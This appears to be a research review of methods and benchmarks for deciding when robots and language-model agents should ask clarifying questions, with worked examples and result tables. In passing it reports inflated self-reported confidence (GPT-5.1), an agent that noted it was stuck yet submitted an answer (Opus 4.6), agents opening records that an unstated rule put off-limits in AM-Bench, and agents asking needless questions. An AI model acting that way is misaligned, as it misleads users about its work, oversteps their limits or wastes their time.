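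Suppose the designer wants the robot to succeed at least 80% of the time and has nine examples in which a person marked the right option. These numbers are invented, and a real system needs many more examples. The model assigned the following probabilities to the right options: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

1. Subtract each probability from 1. This gives error scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
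2. Add one to the number of examples and multiply by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. Take the eighth-lowest score, which is 0.70.
3. From now on, treat an option as plausible if its probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
4. In a new situation, act if exactly one option is plausible, and otherwise ask.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are plausible and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl is plausible and the robot goes ahead. With a target of 90%, step 2 would pick the ninth-lowest score, 0.90, so any option with a probability of at least 0.10 would be plausible, and the robot would ask in both situations.

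The method works because the new situation is like the nine examples, so the right option's error score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among their nine scores. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than 0.70, which puts the right option among the plausible ones. The robot then either carries out that option or offers it to a person, who picks it.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A bad model gives the right options low probabilities in the examples, which lowers the threshold for counting an option as plausible, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the step where the right option had the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label, and adjusted the threshold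 to allow for an unlucky sample.

The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, so a robot with examples from one kitchen has no guarantee in another. The person must always pick the right option when the robot offers it. The text must describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

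In a test in an office kitchen, a real robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it was right 62% of the time. It completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a set level, needed help in 81% of trials to choose equally well. The robot needed help this often partly because Ren and colleagues designed many of the instructions to be ambiguous.

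A robot that asked every time would also meet the target, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that the questions were necessary. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a robot could succeed 85% of the time overall and fail at every instruction of some rare kind. The calculation doesn't distinguish between mistakes either, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as fetching the wrong drink.

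KnowNo still met its target when Ren and colleagues replaced its language model with GPT-3.5, but it then asked for help in 86% of trials. GPT-3.5 tended to favor the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. The extra questions therefore came from a weakness of the model, not from the instructions.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the answer

A person helping KnowNo can make up for a weak model by choosing the right step for it. In other tasks, the user can only explain what they meant. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Who won the US Open?" A model may be unsure of the answer because it doesn't know which event the user means, or because it never learned the result. Asking the user helps only in the first case, because the user doesn't know the result either.

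The entropy of the model's answers is high in both cases. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, measures uncertainty about the user's meaning instead:

1. The language model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It then takes the user's role and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups is the measure of uncertainty.

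The model generated a clarifying question for "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the published example, 80% of the simulated answers were "won" and 20% were "nominated", which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. A model could produce these answers without being able to state how many awards she won, because the answers concern only what the user wants to know.

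Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM with GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how well it picked out the cases where a clarification would correct the model's output. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of the six combinations of task and model, but its areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, so it was never far above chance. In its best setting, GPT-3 asked for clarification on 30% of the questions and got 49% of the benefit of asking on all of them. Plain entropy over GPT-3's answers gave the same 49%.

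These scores also assume good questions and answers. INTENT-SIM only decided when to ask, while GPT-3.5, given a list of the possible meanings, wrote the clarification that the tested model received. A model working alone may do worse, because if its question misses an ambiguity, its simulated answers won't differ over that ambiguity.

### Separate scores in language-model agents

INTENT-SIM has to generate eleven pieces of text for every decision, which would be slow for an agent that takes dozens of steps. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tries a faster approach that also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. At each step, a prompt tells the agent to rate its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, which ranges from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details.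 If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask.

An agent with a single confidence score may report the same low number when it is choosing among many similar shirts as when the user forgot to mention a color. The separate score is meant to distinguish these two cases.

Matsnev tested this in a simulated online shop, WebShop, and a text-based household, ALFWorld, after removing information from half the tasks. For example, a shopping request might no longer mention a color, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the original request. The table gives the average F1 for asking across five language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

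| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate score clearly beats a single one, but it only just beats always asking on ALFWorld and does much worse than it on WebShop. The last row, which is not in Matsnev's results, shows always asking. It scores 0.67, as it would in the CoDraw pilot, because half the tasks are incomplete.

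The method looks better on ALFWorld when measured by accuracy. The agents decided correctly whether to ask in 68% of tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On WebShop they averaged 49%, no better than chance, but the models differed widely. GLM-4.7 was right in 72% of WebShop tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B was right in only 21%, so it mostly asked about complete requests and not about incomplete ones. Perhaps a request for any shirt under a certain price looks easy to satisfy, while a detailed request may not exactly match anything in the shop.

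Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Lowering it to 0.25 raised the average F1 on WebShop by only 0.01, and raising it to 0.75 reduced the average F1 to 0.29. The agents' reports about their own actions were also unreliable. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate in every test, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66.

Length also distorted these scores, as it did in Minecraft. On ALFWorld, combining GPT-5.1's confidence over all the steps of a task predicted failure very well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.90 and 0.96. But when Matsnev replaced the agent's confidence with random numbers, they predicted failure about as well. Failed attempts were longer, and the method of combining the numbers gives longer attempts lower scores.

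Reporting uncertainty may also distract an agent from its task. Across all the tests, average success fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two. This drop is small enough to be chance, but some individual drops were much larger, such as DeepSeek's fall from 54% to 23% on the modified ALFWorld tasks. Matsnev examined attempts that failed only with the second score and found that the agents had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on what to do next.

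## How often language-model agents ask when instructions are incomplete

Matsnev's agents followed a rule to ask once their reported uncertainty reached a threshold. Most agents have no such rule, so the model decides whether to question the user. To measure how often models ask, researchers usually take a task with complete instructions, remove a detail, and let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that has the original instructions.

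### Clarification in ordinary chats

Chat logs give a rough baseline. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) compared chatbot conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. Chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6%, so the paper concludes that models clarify a third as often as people. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots.

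The chatbots did differ in what they did instead. They gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users also had to correct them in 18% of turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. (The requests differ too, so the chatbots may have had a harder job.)

Users were more likely to correct or reword something if they had just done so. In WildChat, the chance was 12% at the first opportunity and 30% right after an earlier correction or rewording. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One misunderstanding may cause the next, or some requests may be hard for a chatbot to get right.

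Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small language model to read a user's message, before any reply, and predict whether the user's next message would build on the reply, clear up an uncertainty or fix a misunderstanding. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.61, where chance is 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 after seeing a few examples. A user's message therefore contains only a weak warning of a coming misunderstanding.

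The RIFTS test contains 1,740 opening messages, chosen because a predictor of trouble in conversations was both confident and right about them. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the appropriate kind of question in about 2% of the cases that called for one and correctly refrained in 96% of the cases that didn't. Their average score was 23%, roughly what a model that never asks would get. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ask whenever a similar predictor expected trouble raised its score to 54%, but part of that gain comes from using the same kind of predictor to choose the test messages.

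### Deleting a detail from a long task

A wrong guess matters more for an agent that works for dozens of steps than for a chatbot. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks covering tool use, code repair and office work in a simulated company. They used a language model to mark the removable pieces of each instruction and sort them into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context. They then deleted one or two pieces from each instruction.

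Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each incomplete task several times to find out whether the gap mattered. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. In the main test, agents could call a tool named "ask_user". A simulated user answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its judgment about everything else.

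The table, from February 2026, gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least once, and the share of tasks it solved without and with the chance to ask. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With complete instructions, the models solved between 87% and 100% of the original tasks.

| Model | Tool use: asked | Tool use: success | Code repair: asked | Code repair: success |
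|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

In most of the tool-use results, being able to ask recovered about half or more of the success lost to incomplete instructions. In code repair, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and it was the only model that gained much. Not asking was sometimes reasonable, because 35 of the 100 gaps were benign and an agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code. But GPT-5.2's 22-point gain shows that some gaps were worth asking about. Office tasks were hard even with complete instructions, and asking added only four to seven points.

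Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can make a task harder for an agent than deleting the detail, because the agent confidently picks a file and carries on.

### How prompts and software change the rate

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Gulati and colleagues tested three of the same models in 300 sessions on office tasks drawn from LHAW. In their May 2026 results, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had reported 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on LHAW's office tasks. The lower rates can't be due to a weak hint in the prompt, which warned that the task might be missing critical information and told the agent to use the question tool. But the sessions covered only seven base tasks, and more of the gaps in those tasks may have looked harmless.

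How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model receives at each step and which tools it can use. Claude Code, for example, has a tool for asking the user a question, while Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses, on 48 tasks in which a goal, context or constraint had been made ambiguous or left out. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3.

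In these October 2026 results, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on tasks with incomplete instructions when using the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5% to 10.7% when using the other three harnesses. The rate varied more across harnesses than across models, although NullClaw accounts for most of the variation across harnesses.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information.

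A prompt that encourages questions can help, but many models then also ask when the instructions are complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software bugs and other issues. GPT-4o shortened each report, dropping details such as code and error messages. Agents received either the full or the shortened version. A neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said questions were critical to success.

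| Model | Neutral: asked about a full report | Neutral: did not ask about a shortened one | Strong: asked about a full report | Strong: did not ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
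| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Llama 3.1 went from asking on about half of all tasks to asking on nearly all of them, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The test should have been easy, because the shortened reports look very different from the full ones. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they would have missed an agent that read the code first and asked later.

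In a separate test, the agents had to ask questions, and GPT-4o answered from the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did with full reports. The other two Claude models solved about 80% as many, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. These models were able to use answers, even though some of them rarely asked when asking was optional.

An agent also asks less if it is told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so the additional questions helped, but the gain per question was smaller.

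### Several gaps in one task

LHAW removes at most two pieces of information from an instruction, and anyone who compares the two versions can see what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in code repair and half in writing database queries. People created the gaps and checked that an agent could not guess the answers. In one task, the user wants a count of "quick pit stops" but never says how quick. In another, the user asks for schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

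Many of these gaps appear only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them in the database tasks, but only 11% when it had the instruction and no access to the database. This supports the reasoning behind the action-taking models in CoDraw, which were expected to notice a missing detail when they had to act. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of the gaps.

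A language model compares each question the agent asks with a list of the task's gaps. If the question matches a gap, the agent receives the stored answer; otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that matched a gap. Their F1, called Ask-F1, falls when the agent misses gaps or asks needless questions. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

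These are the results from April 2026:

| Model | Database: recall | Database: precision | Database: success | Code: recall | Code: precision | Code: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 24% | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 27% | 52% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 35% | 26% | 9% |

When the agents had all the missing information from the start, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the code tasks. Success falls so far without it partly because an agent that asks about four gaps out of five still fails the task.

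Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had these scores on December 5, 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The leaderboard doesn't label the score, but most entries are exact multiples of one task in 300, so they are almost certainly the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but averaged about 24% in the April results. The test has probably changed, so comparing models within the leaderboard is safer than comparing them across the two tables.

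A task was included only if it was nearly impossible to solve without asking. So for most tasks, an agent that solves almost 80% of them must have asked about every gap in at least one of its three attempts. That is a large improvement in eight months. The list gives no Ask-F1 for the newest models, so it doesn't show how many useless questions they ask. The prompt also tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve. Developers may also have trained on the tasks or on similar ones, since 200 of the 300 are public.

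Agents are still better at coding than at knowing what to ask. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on fully specified code repair, while the same model scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The tests use different harnesses and partly different kinds of task, but a lack of programming skill can hardly explain a difference that large.

### Failing to notice a gap

An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap in its instructions, or it may have noticed and guessed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The team first collected questions that three junior researchers had needed to reword. The original versions often lacked scope (such as a place or period), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer.

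They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks. The prompt didn't mention that a question might be incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini read each agent's reasoning and final answer and sorted the run into one of three groups. In a sample of 192 runs, it agreed very closely with human labels (kappa 0.92). The table gives the October 2026 results for questions with all three kinds of information removed. Each cell lists the percentages for ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench, in that order.

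| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 / 12.9 / 12.6 | 7.6 / 13.9 / 32.6 | 74.3 / 73.1 / 54.7 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 12.6 / 12.9 / 51.0 | 87.2 / 86.1 / 48.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 / 0.5 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 15.5 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 84.0 / 80.0 |

In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When only the scope was missing, even GPT-5.4 asked in less than 2% of runs. The answers met the original need much less well. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.61 to 0.22, although part of that drop may come from runs where it asked a question, since a question can't satisfy a scoring guide written for answers. The other two agents' scores fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

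A reader might not spot the problem, because the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs and nose, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Trinh and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Between 76% and 88% of these models' reasoning failures on database tasks came from a false assumption, such as one about what a column meant. Giving the models a way to ask questions changed little, because they were rarely uncertain.

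Missing constraints may be the hardest gaps to notice. When AM-Bench left a rule unstated, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but obeyed the rule in only 4.7% of runs. An agent that doesn't know which report to write soon gets stuck, but one that hasn't been told certain records are off-limits can open them and finish the job. Whether this counts as a failure to ask is debatable, since an agent can't ask about every rule that might exist. Users should therefore state what is off-limits.

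### Noticing a gap and guessing

Claude Opus 4.6 had a different problem in HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, with one category for failures to stay aligned with what the user wanted. In 45% of Opus 4.6's failures in that category, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A better sense of its own uncertainty would not have helped in these cases, because the model had already noted that it was stuck.

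Deep research agents often handled a recognized gap by stating an assumption, but in three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the larger gaps, which would have hurt the answer anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Stating one may also help in a way the score doesn't measure, because a user who reads that the agent assumed a particular country can correct it.

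### Asking too much or about the wrong thing

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in LHAW. A language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the tool-use tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

Some agents ask for information they could find themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the two Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 then averaged about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, did so immediately and averaged six, but obtained about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the person who reported the bug was unlikely to know.

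Newer models also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks about finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases in October 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, 53% of the 609 questions were about something the user had already said, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

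Asking didn't reliably help in this test. On the same task, four models did better in runs where they asked a question, and five did worse. The simulated users were part of the problem. In 78% of their answers they added details that were not in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

GPT-6 Astra's 23% is hard to reconcile with its 65% success on HiL-Bench, where it must have asked in nearly every task it solved. HiL-Bench agents know they can ask an expert, and they soon meet an obstacle they can't get around. An agent looking up information for someone can nearly always produce some answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

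### When the answer arrives

A good question can come too late to help. The full results of Gulati and colleagues' timing experiment show that how quickly an answer loses its value depends on the task and on what information is missing. The experiment used 84 tasks from LHAW and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for tool use only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, by how far through the task the information arrived.

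| Missing information | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

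When a tool-use task leaves out the goal, the agent has to learn it almost immediately. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, but without more information the agents produced JSON. An agent that learned this 10% of the way through wrote CSV from the start. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

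The value of an answer about a missing input falls more gradually as the task proceeds, because the agent can look for the input itself. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and often find the right one. An early answer saves it the search, but a later answer may still prevent a wrong choice at the end.

The window is wider in code repair, where information about the goal still added 25 points at the 90% mark. Some of these tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five marks fell on the same action, which makes the table's rows flatter than they should be. Each row also rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

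Agents waste more work when answers come late, even if the answers help. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of an agent's actions before the answer a fully informed agent would not have taken. In office tasks, this share rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. In tool use, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an unnecessary search can still teach the agent something useful.

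Late clarification often doesn't help agents, but it seldom harms them. In the study's 22 comparisons at the 70% and 90% marks, agents that received the information did worse only six times, three of those times by a single percentage point. These results don't support the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

Gulati and colleagues also conclude that no model asks at the best time. In their 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. That would be far too late to ask about a missing goal in tool use, but the sessions used office tasks, where information about the goal made no measurable difference at any point. Agents succeeded 8% to 12% of the time with that information, depending on when they received it, and 12% of the time without it. The agents may well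 have asked too late, but these tasks were too hard for an earlier answer to show a benefit.

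## Training agents to ask by rewarding the result

Recorded dialogues show when people asked, and an uncertainty threshold makes an agent ask when it is unsure. Neither method checks whether a question did any good. Reinforcement learning can check this, because the agent finishes the task and gets a score for the result. A round of training usually has four steps:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and either asks a question or acts.
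2. If it asks, a simulated user that has the complete request answers. The agent can then ask again or act.
3. A program scores the finished task.
4. The learning algorithm changes the agent's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Many recent methods build on GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same request several times and the algorithm compares the scores. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The algorithm then makes everything the agent wrote in the first two attempts more likely and everything in the other two less likely, so training doesn't require a record of when a person would have asked.

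### The problem of credit

A score at the end doesn't show whether a question helped. If the agent asks a pointless question in the first attempt and then guesses correctly, that question gets an advantage of 1. If it asks the right question in the third attempt but misuses the answer, that question gets an advantage of −1.

The game 20 Questions, which *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses for training, illustrates the problem. The agent gets a reward only if it names the secret word within 20 turns, so in a lost game the best question and the worst both earn nothing. It can take a great many games for such errors to average out. And if the agent never asks in any attempt, training can't compare asking with not asking. This may be why the household robot trained by Ramrakhya and colleagues did so badly when they rewarded only completed subtasks.

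### CIGAsk

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) give each clarifying question its own reward. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a language model to answer questions such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The model can think, ask the user for clarification, or answer. GPT-4o plays the user, who in this example meant 2019.

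The first new reward measures how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer:

gain = ln P(right answer, given the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The second reward is a bonus at the end of the attempt, which depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

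| Request | Agent asked | Agent did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The final answer also gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well its words match the right answer. The total is:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × gain for each question + bonus

Suppose the agent asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 (invented numbers). The gain is ln 4, or 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. If the agent then answers correctly, the 0.30 bonus brings its total to 1 + 0.42 + 0.30 = 1.72. If the agent instead asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request, the gain is about 0, and a wrong answer leaves a total of 0.30. An agent that guesses without asking gets 0.70 if it is right and −0.30 if it is wrong.

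The learning algorithm rescales the gains separately instead of using this total directly. It applies each gain only to the question that produced it, and applies the answer score and the bonus to the whole attempt. A useful question can therefore get credit even if the agent then answers wrongly.

Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn and tested the resulting models on 1,952 questions about financial reports from the PACIFIC dataset.

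| Version | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

When rewarded only for its answer, the model learned to ask about fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. The bonus accounts for most of the asking, while the gain mainly improves the answers that follow a question. When the model in training scored its own questions, instead of the frozen copy scoring them, the answer score fell to 0.607. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

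The full version still asks too often. About 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so in 100 requests it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making six in ten of its questions unnecessary. The method doesn't always have this effect. With the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

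### CLEAT

A reply can reveal a lot about the user without changing what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline helps the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers only reveals a preference.

Their method, CLEAT, values a question by its effect on the task:

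value of a question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

Both averages start from the same point in the conversation, with the same user goal and the same agent. Suppose two attempts that ask about the deadline score 1 and 1, and two that carry on without asking score 1 and 0. The value of the question is the difference between the averages, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If attempts that ask about the airline also average 0.5, that question has a value of 0. An agent that carries on may still ask something later, so the value measures only what this question adds.

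The amount of information in an answer can be a very poor guide to how much it helps with the task. Suppose the task is to name the result of a coin toss, and the user also has a secret number from 1 to 1,000. Learning the number provides about 10 bits of information but leaves the agent with a 50% chance of success, while learning the result of the toss provides only one bit and makes success certain.

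The value of a question also depends on how well the agent uses the answer. In one travel task, the simulated user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this preference into a search that didn't work, while the trained model found suitable flights. The expected-regret formula assumes that the agent acts as well as possible once it knows the goal. CLEAT instead measures what the agent actually does as it learns.

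At each point it examines, CLEAT normally runs five attempts to the end. Two carry on, two ask the question that looks most promising, and one asks a different question. The results train two models:

- A small network, the controller, learns to predict the value of each possible question.
- The agent learns from each attempt's score, measured against attempts that carried on. A correction keeps questions from counting more just because the controller picks them often.

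After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise it leaves the rest of the task to the agent.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and compared CLEAT with 13 other methods in ten test settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten, although several leads were smaller than the variation between runs. Its largest lead was in travel planning, where it scored 63.7% and the next best method scored 50.5%.

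One of the tests, IN3, measures whether an agent recognizes incomplete instructions. CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the incomplete ones, but an agent that always asks would score 100%. CLEAT's overall judgment accuracy, which also counts whether the agent proceeds when an instruction is complete, was 83.95%. An agent that always asks will also do well on this measure if most instructions are incomplete, so neither figure alone is enough to show how well CLEAT judges when to ask.

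CLEAT's overall accuracy, 83.95%, is a weighted average of its accuracy on incomplete and complete instructions. Since it scored 85.6% on the incomplete ones, it must have scored below 83.95% on the complete ones, which means it asked needlessly about more than 16% of them. That share would be 18% if half the instructions were complete and 31% if only a tenth were.

Neither figure measures the quality of the questions. On IN3, CLEAT's questions recovered 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, another test whose tasks leave out information, CLEAT obtained everything it needed only 35% of the time.

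### A reward for learning the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, called the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of another agent. The agent handles customer service requests in τ-bench, a test with simulated airline and retail customers. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier either asks the customer one question or asks nothing.

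Its reward resembles the gain in CIGAsk, but it is based on the customer's whole goal rather than the answer to one question. The clarifier model computes the log-probability of the true goal's text with and without the latest question and reply. The reward is the difference divided by the length of the goal, and staying silent gets a reward of 0.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Before the agent asks anything, the average log probability of the goal's text is −3.2649. When the agent asks about the payment method, the customer gives the card number, and the average rises to −2.6153, for a reward of 0.6496. This makes each piece of the goal's text about 1.9 times as likely on average. If the agent only asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the average falls to −3.3193, for a reward of about −0.054.

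Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The clarifier had trained only on retail tasks, yet success rose more on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail tasks (1.4 points). The airline gain amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent.

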